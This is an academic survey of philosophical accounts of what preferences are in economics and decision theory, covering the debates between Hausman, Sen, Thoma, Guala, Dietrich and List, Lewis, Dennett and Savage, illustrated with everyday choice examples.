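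In ordinary speech, people often use "prefer" for something less than a total evaluation. They count tastes and plans towards a preference but treat a promise as a separate consideration that competes with it, which is why most of us would say that Bonnie, who stayed home to babysit, preferred to go out. Hausman accepts that economists have revised the everyday concept. He treats "preferences are total" as a decision about how to build models, not a hypothesis that an experiment might refute. He thinks this decision is sensible for explaining and predicting choices but bad for understanding how people deliberate.

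Thoma is less sure that it helps with explanation. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she argues that once we have found a pattern in someone's choices, the mental states that best explain it will mostly be partial evaluations. This seems right about Jill. We learn more from hearing that she felt she owed her uncle something but couldn't face the hospital than from hearing that the phone call was at the top of her list. Hausman can agree, because he distinguishes a preference from what it depends on, and Jill's total ranking depends on her partial rankings, among other things. But then the total ranking is an intermediate step in the explanation, and often a less interesting one than the partial rankings.

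### Sen on commitment

Amartya Sen is the best-known opponent of the single ranking. In 1973 he argued that choices also reflect social codes and a sense of duty, so a guest might politely take the dish she likes less. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools," he complained that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarize her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually chooses, although she would have to be a bit of a fool not to distinguish these things.

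Sen's main argument relies on a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. An economist who thinks people only pursue their own welfare can easily explain sympathy, since ending the torture would also end your distress. Commitment is harder to explain, because you may act on it while expecting to end up worse off.

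Hausman agrees with Sen that what people choose can differ from what makes them better off. He gives the example of Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate. She could consistently prefer this while correctly believing that the result won't affect her, or even that a Democratic Senate would be better for her, because preferring something is different from thinking it better for oneself. He objects that Sen offers economists only two main readings of "preference", as what makes a person better off and as what she chooses. A total ranking is neither. In Hausman's view, commitments help shape the ranking, so one ordering can guide choice as long as nobody also expects it to measure welfare.

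Sen and Hausman disagree about whether anyone ever chooses against her preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes acting on a commitment as choosing something that leads to an outcome we don't subjectively prefer. On Hausman's account, this is impossible. *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (Lehtinen 2013), a review of Hausman's book, discusses a case of Sen's that illustrates the disagreement. Sen is on a plane and lowers his window shade so that the passenger next to him can play a silly computer game. Sen thinks that courtesy can lead him to do this against his preferences, perhaps as a constraint he imposes on himself.

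Hausman replies that courtesy isn't a genuine constraint, because nothing prevents Sen from leaving the shade up. Even if we treat it as one, he says, leaving the shade up is no longer among Sen's options, so Sen hasn't passed over anything he preferred. Given that Sen accepts the rules of courtesy, he most prefers to lower the shade.

Lehtinen finds this unpersuasive because it is not very plausible that Sen preferred to lower the shade, and the reply works only for someone who already believes that preferences are total. This criticism is fair. Hausman and Sen agree that Sen wanted the shade up, thought he ought to lower it, and lowered it. They differ only over which part of this to call his preference. *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) adds that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals include concern for others.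 But no example of this kind could refute Hausman, because by his definition any rule that affects what someone chooses also affects her total ranking, whether or not following the rule is one of her goals.

The case for total rankings has to be that they are useful. Hausman gives several reasons for using a single notion of preference, among them that it matches what economists do and roughly fits everyday usage. Lehtinen thinks these reasons matter much less than the argument from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

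Suppose Ana and Ben each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever Ben does, Ana earns a dollar more by defecting, and the same holds for Ben. If money were all that mattered to them, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would defect although both would be better off if both cooperated.

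Many people cooperate in situations like this. Suppose Ana would feel bad enough about exploiting a cooperative partner to cancel out $2 of her winnings. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth only 2 to her, less than the 3 she gets from cooperating, though against a defector she still gets 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. She will therefore cooperate if she expects Ben to. On Hausman's approach, these new numbers are her real payoffs, and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. If we instead keep the dollar amounts as her preferences and treat her scruples separately, we can no longer predict from the description of the game what she will do. "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" Hausman asks, in a passage that Lehtinen quotes.

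Lehtinen points out that Sen can reply that commitment might enter through the solution concept instead of through preferences. A solution concept is a rule for picking out which combinations of choices count as the solution of a game. Game theorists already need one in addition to payoffs, as the revised example shows. If Ben has the same scruples as Ana, then both cooperating and both defecting are stable, because neither player would gain by switching alone, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen. Lehtinen doubts that anyone could easily formalize Sen's reply, and still favours putting everything that motivates the players into the payoffs. That looks right, but it only makes total rankings the most convenient way to model committed people, and other ways remain possible.

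### Preference as a judgement or a belief

Some philosophers think a preference is more than a ranking. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley treats it as a judgement that, all things considered, one prospect is more desirable than another as something to choose. He sometimes uses "choiceworthiness" instead of "desirability". James Joyce took a similar view in his 1999 book on causal decision theory. Agents make this judgement based on their own beliefs and desires, so it can be rational even if it rests on a factual mistake.

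Bradley has in mind a person who is deciding what to do. If Ana is wondering whether to change jobs, she is trying to work out which job would be worth having, not just what she already wants, and her conclusion is a judgement. Bradley also thinks that judgements and other mental states can be consistent or inconsistent in a way that mere choices can't, and that conditions such as transitivity are therefore demands on a person's mental states.

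A problem with treating preferences as conscious judgements is that people often choose without judging anything. Ana, for example, might order coffee while reading the news on her phone. Hausman's account requires only a ranking that led her to order it, but if a preference has to be a conscious judgement, she may not have had one. Bradley allows a looser reading for cases where an observer is explaining someone else's behaviour. The observer can attribute a desire wherever something plays the causal role of one, even if the agent never formed a judgement.

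Ana's choices among gambles put tea three quarters of the way from water to coffee. But she could have judged each pair of gambles without ever judging how much better coffee is than tea. Her utilities would then describe the structure of her judgements without measuring an extra judgement of degree, which is also how most economists understand utility. This raises a further problem, because Bradley wants utilities to measure an attitude that comes in degrees.

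An even stronger view is that preferring coffee to tea is believing that coffee is better. Preferences would then be true or false, and open to evidence like any other belief. The simplest version of this view fails when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an old headache pill is certain to do Ana 1 unit of good, while a new one has a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units and otherwise does nothing. She thinks the old pill would probably turn out better. But the expected goodness of the new pill is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, and she could reasonably prefer it.

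The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that decision theory refutes a related thesis, that the strength of a rational person's desire for a thing equals the strength of her belief that it would be good. Broome (1991) replied in *Desire, belief and expectation* that nobody need accept that thesis, but everyone should accept a different one, that a rational person's desire for a thing matches its expected goodness. Ana's preference for the new pill fits Broome's thesis. It would also fit a more careful belief, that the new pill is the better bet, so the example doesn't rule out every view on which preferences are beliefs. Even if a rational person's desires always match expected goodness, it doesn't follow that a desire is a belief about expected goodness.

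### Angner's objections

Erik Angner rejects both Hausman's account and the idea that economists need one. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), he takes Hausman to mean that a preference is a subjective judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. This reading has some support in Hausman's book, which argued that people could arrive at a complete and transitive ranking only by judging between competing considerations. According to Angner, this commits economists to a theory of how preferences form, in which people weigh their partial rankings and combine them into a total one.

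Economists would face problems if they were committed to the theory that preferences are the product of extensive thinking. Their own models of how preferences form and change don't work like that, and the economists who built the standard theory after the Second World War took preferences as given and refused to explain where they came from. Angner also thinks that cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted this idea.

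In 2023 Hausman conceded that some of his wording had invited this interpretation, but denied that he held the view. Nobody could weigh every consideration bearing on every possible alternative, so there is no theory of how people do it, and economists don't need one. When they attribute a complete ranking to someone they are idealizing, and they usually leave others to explain where the ranking came from. Hausman says the post-war economists were wrong about their own practice, which required them to treat preferences as subjective whatever they said.

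Hausman wants economists to say a little about where preferences come from. They should at least explain how preferences among actions depend on preferences among consequences and on beliefs about how likely those consequences are. Otherwise they could explain every choice only by saying that the person preferred what she chose.

Angner's other objection is that "preference" in economics doesn't need an explicit definition. Similarly, the axioms of geometry relate points to lines without defining either, and we can apply them to anything that behaves as they require. On this view, Hausman has described one kind of thing that fits the theory, or in Angner's words "a useful model of the theory", rather than discovered what preferences are. Hausman answers that only one interpretation of the assumptions is plausible, even if they may appear to allow several. He also thinks that economists who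 leave the concept undefined tend to misdescribe their own work, for example by equating preferences with choices.

### Thin and thick senses of evaluation

Hausman's defence against Angner depends on the thin sense he now gives to "evaluation". In 2023 he wrote that to call preferences evaluations is to say only that they are rankings that influence choices. This implies nothing about where a ranking came from, how stable it is or whether it is rational, so a ranking that grew out of habit or advertising is as much an evaluation as one that Ana reached after a week of thought. In the thick sense, to evaluate coffee above tea is to take coffee to be better. Angner read Hausman in the thick sense, and Lehtinen leaned towards it too in explaining that preferences are evaluations because they are "more akin to judgements than feelings".

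The five assumptions support only the thin sense. In the example of Ana's coffee, "ranks higher" can mean nothing more than "comes higher in an ordering that, together with her beliefs, produces her choices". This ordering is still comparative and motivating, must include everything that affects her choices, and covers the options as she understands them. The argument doesn't require her to think that coffee is better.

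In humans the two senses usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose Ana smokes, sincerely judges that it would be better not to, and lights a cigarette anyway because of a craving. In the thick sense, she evaluates not smoking more highly. In the thin sense, she ranks smoking higher, because the ranking covers everything that influenced her choice other than beliefs and constraints, including the craving. Hausman accepts that the economists' concept is of little use for studying weakness of will. But the case also shows a tension in his idea of a total ranking. He describes the ranking both as including whatever influences choice and as reflecting all the considerations the agent finds relevant. Ana's craving influences her choice, but she may not regard it as a consideration in favour of smoking.

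Even the thin sense requires more than the behavioural account does, because a ranking has to influence the choice, and a pattern that an observer could describe with a ranking is not enough. Two versions of the drinks robot could always fetch the same drink from the same menu. One follows a separate stored instruction for each menu. The other stores a list of coffee, tea and water, in that order, and fetches the highest available drink. The list is a ranking and influences what the robot fetches, so it would count as an evaluation in the thin sense if we applied Hausman's words to machines. It would be much harder to argue, from a list of three drinks, that the robot takes coffee to be better than tea.

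## Preference as a functional state or disposition

Some philosophers think that preferences in general are like the drinks robot's stored list. They define a preference by its role in producing or explaining behaviour, and they think it can play that role without being a conscious comparison.

### As real as electrons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Physicists observe electrons indirectly, through the trails of condensed vapour they leave in a cloud chamber, and believe in electrons because their best theories require them. Economists likewise observe choices, and their best theories of choice include preferences.

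The argument has three premises. First, the best theories of economic decision-making are committed to preferences, meaning that every situation that would make such a theory true contains something that plays the role of a preference. Second, people in any normal science provisionally accept whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Third, economics is a normal science. It follows that economists should provisionally accept that preferences are real.

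This establishes only that something real corresponds to the ordering in the theory. Dietrich and List think it is a mental state because of the role it plays. A belief represents how things are from the agent's perspective, and a preference motivates the agent to act. Strict functionalists say that playing such a role is all there is to being a mental state. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of a mental state. They leave open whether mental states also have features that only the person who has them can detect, such as how they feel.

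Moscati objects that this makes everything in decision theory real by fiat, and that researchers don't agree on which theory is best. Some, following Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer, explain decisions by simple rules of thumb, without mentioning preferences. If theirs is the best theory, the same argument supports the reality of the rules and gives no reason to believe in preferences.

Dietrich and List could accept the point about rival theories. They criticise Gul and Pesendorfer for assuming that economic theories must be about maximizing something, and they name Simon's and Gigerenzer's theories as serious contenders. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether theories that include preferences explain behaviour best. That is an empirical question, which also weakens the charge of fiat.

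Dietrich and List admit that for some agents the question of what a preference is is mainly metaphysical. If Ana's choices from every menu fit an ordering, the choices and the ordering determine each other. The question becomes practical when several explanations fit the same choices. They take an example from Sen, in which a dinner guest always passes over the largest apple on offer, whatever its size. Perhaps she wants to be polite more than she wants a big apple, or perhaps she wants the big apple and a rule of manners holds her back. Dietrich and List think there is a fact about which explanation is right, because the two involve different processes in her mind and would lead her to report different reasons. They add that the explanations may also predict different choices in new situations, though a behaviourist can take those choices into account too. The reports are better evidence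 against behaviourism, because two guests could differ in what they sincerely report without differing in any choice.

Economists can treat preferences as mental states without explaining behaviour in terms of the brain. Suppose a cat appears in the kitchen whenever its owner prepares food. We could try to explain this by tracing the signals from the cat's nose through its brain to its legs, or we could say that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler and easier to adjust. If the smell comes from the living room instead, we can predict that the cat will go there, whereas the neural explanation would need an enormous amount of new information. So even if the facts about the brain determine all the facts about the mind, they needn't provide the best explanation of behaviour. Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer confused the mind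 with the brain, and presented an argument for "brainless economics" as an argument for mindless economics. Dietrich and List still accept brain scans as evidence when two theories of choice are otherwise hard to tell apart.

### A person and a committee with the same cycle

Francesco Guala accepts much of this but rejects the word "mental". In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), he treats preferences as dispositions. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, meaning that something about salt makes it dissolve when put there. We can know this without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, Ana's preference for coffee over tea is a disposition to take coffee in certain circumstances.

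Those circumstances include her beliefs, for example that the café has coffee today. This is why Guala thinks preferences can't simply be behaviour. Two people may go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly believes his favourite is closed.

Many mechanisms can underlie one disposition, even in one person. Guala describes a man who once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. He refused first on a gut feeling, then because he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and finally out of habit. He still had the same preference on all three occasions.

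Treating a preference as a disposition explains little about how a choice comes about. Molière similarly made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala answers that choice theorists use preferences to explain behaviour, while psychologists explain why people's preferences have the shape they do. He sees this division in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In it, people value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains. Guala reads the resulting utility curve as an ordinary description of dispositions, and he finds the psychology in the separate account of how people simplify gambles before they compare them.

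In humans, then, the mechanisms behind preferences are mostly psychological. To show that they needn't be, Guala compares a person buying a car with a university committee hiring a lecturer. The buyer ranks three cars on comfort, speed and price, and the three members of the committee rank three candidates:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | car X | car Y | car Z |
| Speed | car Z | car X | car Y |
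| Price | car Y | car Z | car X |
| First member | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Second member | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Third member | Jones | Brown | Smith |

Weighing all three attributes is hard work, so whenever the buyer compares two cars, he picks the one that is better on more of them. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so his preferences form a cycle.

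The committee's choices also form a cycle. University rules require it to compare candidates two at a time and decide by majority. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. If we replace X with Smith, Y with Jones and Z with Brown, the two halves of the table are identical.

But the two cycles have different causes. The buyer's comes from a shortcut that saves him mental effort, and psychologists can study when people use it. The committee's comes from the voting rule, and none of its members has circular preferences or is taking a shortcut. The university would have to change the rule to remove the cycle, because presenting the candidates differently wouldn't.

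According to Guala, most economists use "mental" to refer to what the psychology of human decisions studies, and that psychology doesn't explain the committee's cycle. Researchers apply choice theory still more widely. When laboratory mice have to work for different kinds of water, their behaviour fits a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A family in which one parent prefers the sea and the other the mountains may split its holidays evenly between them, although neither parent prefers an even split. Guala doubts that any one science will explain where all these preferences come from, and he assigns committees to sociology, robots to engineering and humans to psychology.

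A functionalist can reply that the possibility of many mechanisms for one role is central to functionalism. Guala answers that economists were arguing over how much psychology to include in their models, and that a philosopher's broad definition of "mental" does not settle that question. This is a good reason for economists to avoid the word, but it leaves little disagreement about preferences themselves. Like Dietrich and List, Guala regards preferences as real causes of behaviour that we can study without looking at the brain. He disagrees with them mainly about whether to call the committee's preferences mental, which does not affect any prediction about whom the committee will hire.

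In 2023 Hausman called Guala's argument compelling. He accepted that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, though with different causes. He conceded that his own account covers only human preferences, and is to that extent less general than one that identifies preferences with choices. In the same article, however, he argued against Thoma that a disposition to choose something if one came to have a certain belief is already a mental preference. He can hold both views only if a committee's beliefs aren't mental in the relevant sense. Guala thinks they aren't, because what a committee "believes" about a candidate depends on the CVs, references and interviews it is allowed to consider, and its rules can exclude a fact that every member knows.

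### Preferences from the best interpretation

Functionalists and Guala look for something in the agent that leads to its choices. Interpretivists start from the agent's behaviour as a whole and ask which beliefs and desires would make the most sense of it. On their view, to have a preference is to be an agent whose best overall interpretation includes that preference.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the workings of his body, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means by his words. Lewis isn't asking how anyone could find these things out in practice. He wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones. His answer is that a correct interpretation must conform, more or less, to principles that are built into our ordinary understanding of people. He lists six, of which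 two matter most for preference:

- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the ways he could have moved, the one he did should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it.
- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, which roughly means what we would have believed and desired in his place, with his evidence and training.

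An example shows why Lewis needs both rationalization and charity. Suppose Ana faces two covered cups, one of coffee and one of tea, and reaches for the left one. Perhaps coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0, and she is 90 per cent sure that the coffee is on the left. Reaching left then has an expected utility of 0.9 and reaching right 0.1. But the figures are the same if tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and she is 90 per cent sure that the tea is on the left. Rationalization allows both interpretations. If Ana has just watched someone pour coffee into the left cup, charity excludes the second, because she has no reason to believe that the tea is on the left.

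Her evidence therefore helps determine what she prefers, so two people who move in the same way can have different preferences. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

Lewis thought this use of expected utility was compatible with relying on common sense, and described decision theory as a systematic account of platitudes about belief, desire and choice. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, dispute the claim that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what an agent believes, desires and means. Lewis assumed that questions about an agent's mind that the physical facts leave open have no determinate answer. He accepted that this happens when no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, as with the confused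 desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations of someone could both fit perfectly. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of an interpretation. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, we can assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock, or we can adopt what he calls the intentional stance. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. We start with basic desires for things such as food, comfort and survival, and add desires for whatever it believes to be a means to them, but stranger desires need a special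 explanation.

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He includes even a thermostat, though he grants it very few of either. He excludes a lectern, because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no new power to predict. We already know that it will stay put, without supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there.

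This can make preferences seem to exist only for observers who can't predict behaviour from physics alone. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can calculate from the motions of particles exactly how a stockbroker will move his fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see him as an agent, they won't realise that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. In Dennett's view, they would be missing a real pattern. He holds that anyone may choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. He also accepts that two interpretations of a person may tie as the best predictors, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

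Dennett's account requires less than the functional account, which says a preference must be a state inside the agent. He separates the claim that people's behaviour has this pattern from the claim that their brains have a matching pattern, with an inner state for each belief and desire. He expects some version of the second claim to turn out true, because it is hard to see how else a finite brain could be so versatile. But someone can doubt that claim without doubting that people have beliefs and desires.

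### Describing people and advising them

The right interpretation of decision theory may depend on what we use it for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, compares the view that utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real with the view that they merely represent an agent's preferences. He argues that the first view is better for describing how people decide, but that we need the second to say how they ought to decide.

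The first view seems better for description because a number that merely summarises Ana's preferences can't explain them. It is less clear which view is better for advice. If Ana's utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water are real strengths of desire, a coin toss between coffee and water has the same average utility as tea. But it isn't clear why that should make her indifferent between them, since she might reasonably prefer the tea because it is certain. If her utilities only represent her preferences, this problem doesn't arise. Preferring the tea just means that its number should be more than halfway from water to coffee, and the theory's only advice is to keep her preferences consistent.

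Both halves of Okasha's conclusion have opponents. Thoma would read preferences as choices even when the aim is to explain what people do. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, sets out an argument against the other half. According to this argument, a theory in which choices reveal preferences and utility merely measures them gives too little guidance, because it can't restrict what an agent does in new situations. Okasha's contrast is about utilities and degrees of belief, so it doesn't settle what preferences are. Someone could consistently hold that Ana's preferences are inner states and that her utilities are only a way of writing them down.

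### What is enough for a preference

| Account | What is enough for Ana to prefer coffee to tea |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | She takes coffee over tea, or would, and her choices fit an ordering. |
| Dispositional | Something about her, of whatever kind, would lead her to take coffee over tea, given her beliefs. |
| Functional | She has a state that plays the role of such a preference in motivating her. |
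| Interpretivist | The best overall interpretation of her behaviour includes this preference. |
| Evaluative, thin sense | She has a total ranking with coffee above tea, and it influences her choices. |
| Evaluative, thick sense | She takes coffee to be better, all things considered, and this helps cause her choices. |

Dietrich and List's view is close to the functional account, but they treat the functional role as evidence of a mental preference and leave open whether playing that role is enough to count as one.

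All six accounts are likely to agree about Ana on an ordinary morning, but they disagree about whether the hiring committee prefers Smith to Jones. On Guala's account it does, because it is disposed to choose Smith when those two are the candidates. On the behavioural account it doesn't, at least when all three candidates are considered, because no ordering fits its choices. A functionalist would have to decide whether a voting rule together with three members' opinions counts as a state of the committee. An interpretivist has to treat the committee as roughly rational, and may find no clear answer when its choices are cyclical. On the thick evaluative account, the committee prefers Smith only if the committee itself, as distinct from its members, can judge one candidate better than another.

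## Whether choices alone fix preferences, and whether preferences explain choices

Critics of the behavioural account argue that we can't tell what people prefer from their choices unless we also know what they believe. They add that people have preferences between outcomes they could never choose between, and that a preference can't cause a choice if it is the choice. Defenders have an answer to each objection, though some answers give up part of what made the account attractive.

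### The same choice from opposite preferences

Opposite preferences can lead to the same choice, as in Guala's pizzeria example. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, and Tony goes there because he believes Pizza Vesuvio, his favourite, is closed.

People can also be wrong about what an option is. Beck discusses an example of Thoma's in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers eating a spoonful of wasabi to going without would expect Sam to do it again.

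Samuelson's theory didn't face this problem because it was about shoppers who know everything relevant about the goods on sale. But many later economic models include one function for the agent's utilities and another for her degrees of belief. As Beck points out, the utility function in such a model doesn't alone determine what she chooses, so it can't just be a description of her choices.

A behaviourist might try to define beliefs by choices as well. Guala thinks this is circular. To infer from Tony's dinner that he thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, we must already know that he prefers it, and to infer that he prefers it, we must already know that he thinks it is closed.

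### Deriving beliefs and utilities together

The best-known way out of the circle is to derive beliefs and utilities together from a much larger set of choices. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that this is possible if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. In his theory, the agent ranks acts. An act is any assignment of a consequence to each possible state of the world, such as coffee if it rains and water if it stays dry.

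*Context-dependent Utilities* explains that the derivation finds probabilities first and then utilities. Suppose Ana can choose between a free coffee tomorrow if it rains and a free coffee tomorrow if it stays dry. If she chooses the first, we conclude that she thinks rain is more likely. To get a number, we can compare rain with a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. If she is indifferent between coffee if it rains and coffee if the ticket is 80 or lower, we put her probability of rain at 0.8. We can then use her probabilities and her choices among gambles to find her utilities, as in the earlier example of coffee, tea and water. According to Savage's theorem, only one probability function fits her preferences and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only one utility function does.

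The first stage assumes that a coffee is worth as much to Ana in the rain as in dry weather. Suppose instead that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but enjoys coffee much more in the rain, so that its utility is 4 in rain and 1 in dry weather. A coffee whatever the weather then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Other combinations of probabilities and utilities give the same result:

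| Probability of rain | Utility of coffee in rain | Utility of coffee in dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2/3 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

The rows also agree about every other act. Suppose that tea is worth half as much as coffee in any weather. Tea if it rains and coffee if it stays dry then comes to 1.5 in each row. In general, let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(s, x) the utility of prize x in that state. Take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and set

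v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s)/q(s).

Then q(s)v(s, x) = p(s)u(s, x) in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility and Ana's choices stay the same.

Savage's conditions rule out some ways the weather could affect the value of a drink. For example, Ana can't prefer coffee to tea in the rain and tea to coffee in dry weather. But the conditions allow rain to make every drink four times as valuable. In that case, Savage's method produces the last row of the table and gives Ana a 0.8 probability of rain, although she thinks the probability is 0.5.

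Choices determine a unique probability only after the theorist has decided which prizes have a constant value. Suppose that Ana cares only about money, thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and can sell a coffee voucher for $4 if it rains but only $1 if it stays dry. An economist who pays her in cash will find that she is indifferent between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry, and will put her probability of rain at 0.5. An economist who pays her in vouchers will find that she values one voucher if it rains as much as four if it stays dry. This economist will put her probability of rain at 0.8, but both economists would predict the same bets.

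Savage had noticed a related problem and blamed it on the simplified "small world" in which the theorist frames the choice. In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) trace it to equivalent representations that treat different acts as constant. They also prove that a unique answer is possible without assuming that any prize has a constant value, by introducing hypothetical acts in which an extra experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. For example, Ana might have to compare an even chance of coffee in the rain or water in dry weather with another lottery over both drinks and weather. Nobody can actually offer her this choice, so she can only tell us what she would choose.

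A behaviourist could reply that Ana's preferences among acts are the same in every row of the table, and that these are the only preferences that matter. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* counters that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, if they assign the agent very different degrees of belief. The rows also differ on something that looks like a preference. In the first two, coffee is worth more to Ana in the rain, and in the third the weather makes no difference. If we set the probability of rain at 0.9, coffee is worth about 2.2 in the rain and 5 in dry weather, so she seems to like it better when it is dry. Her choices among drinks and bets can't determine which of these is right, because she can't choose the weather.

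Even a unique representation might not describe the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare the theorem's result to describing a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, a description that may fit even though the machine isn't a teller. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in peril and knows how to do it, but he keeps acting to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because it derives them only from his dispositions to act.

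Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who calls such a state of mind impossible is adding an assumption about how beliefs and desires are connected to action, which the theorem doesn't supply. If the assumption is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. People often give in to temptation against their better judgement, and many who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. If the assumption isn't empirical, they think the resulting view is uninteresting.

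The Holmes example won't persuade someone who thinks utilities are only summaries of choices, since it relies on Holmes having utilities that his choices don't reflect. It is more of a problem for a behaviourist who wants to use the theorem to find out what Tony really believes about Pizza Vesuvio.

### Beliefs in the description of options

Thoma's limited mentalism treats an agent's preferences as patterns in her choices but doesn't try to define her beliefs that way. Economists need her beliefs only to describe the options she chooses among. Beck quotes two conditions on these descriptions. They must be consistent with what she believes about the nature and consequences of her actions, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. They must also include any feature that affects her choices, in the sense that she would sometimes choose differently depending on whether she believed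 it was present.

On this proposal, Sam picked a spoonful of avocado cream, and the wasabi was never among the options. Vincent chose Pizza Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Pizza Vesuvio, whereas Tony chose it believing he couldn't. We therefore can't infer from Tony's choice which of the two he prefers.

Hausman finds it awkward that we can no longer say the two men made the same choice. An observer who watches them walk into the restaurant can't see which option either took. That is a loss for anyone who wanted economics to start from observable facts, but it doesn't show the proposal is wrong. Our ordinary idea of choice may already involve belief. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, points out that on one reading, a diner chooses lobster only if she knows or intends that her movements will bring her a lobster. On that reading, Sam didn't choose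 wasabi.

Beck's main objection is to Thoma's second condition, that a description should include the features that would change the agent's choice and leave out the rest. Beck thinks the obvious reason to include only those features is that the agent's motives respond to them. If so, Thoma's condition picks out the same features as an existing proposal by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, on which a description should include whatever the agent's preferences respond to. Economists would then need to collect the same information under either proposal, and Thoma would only have relabelled it.

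This seems too quick, because two tests can pick out the same features even if only one requires us to know about motives. Suppose Ana switches from coffee to tea whenever she learns she has a meeting. We can conclude that meetings belong in the description of her options without knowing whether she is worried about her nerves or superstitious about coffee. Beck is probably right that some motive explains the switch, but a behaviourist can accept that choices have causes inside the agent and deny only that "preference" is a name for them.

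It is harder to explain how we find out what Tony believes. If we ask him, we have to assume that he wants to answer truthfully, and if we watch what he does, we face Guala's circle again. Hausman argues that economists who attribute beliefs in these ways rely on preferences in the mental sense without admitting it. He also suggests that Thoma could reply that economists can take beliefs as given and leave it to others to explain how we know them.

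Thoma's reply therefore saves the definition of preference as a pattern in choices, provided that "choices" means choices among options as the agent understands them. It doesn't save the attempt to base economics on choices alone. Guala objects that admitting beliefs brings back the kind of psychological concept that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. This is a good objection to someone with Samuelson's early aims, but Thoma defends the account mainly because it covers agents who decide in very different ways, which doesn't require eliminating beliefs.

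### Outcomes that nobody can choose between

Suppose Ana has to pick a café and Ben will then order for both of them. One café serves coffee and tea, and the other serves only cocoa. Ana ranks coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. She should pick the first café if she expects Ben to order coffee, and the second if she expects him to order tea. Her ranking of coffee above tea matters to her decision, although she never gets to choose between them. Ben's ranking matters too, because she has to predict his order. If she picks the second café, he will have no chance to reveal his ranking of coffee and tea.

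Hausman argues on these grounds that game theory can't define preferences by choices. Game theorists assign each player utilities for the possible outcomes of a game, but a player chooses only a strategy, and the outcome also depends on the other players. Beck makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version, Ana defects because she ranks $4 above $3 and $1 above nothing. But she can't choose between $4 and $3, because she gets either amount only if Ben cooperates, which is up to him.

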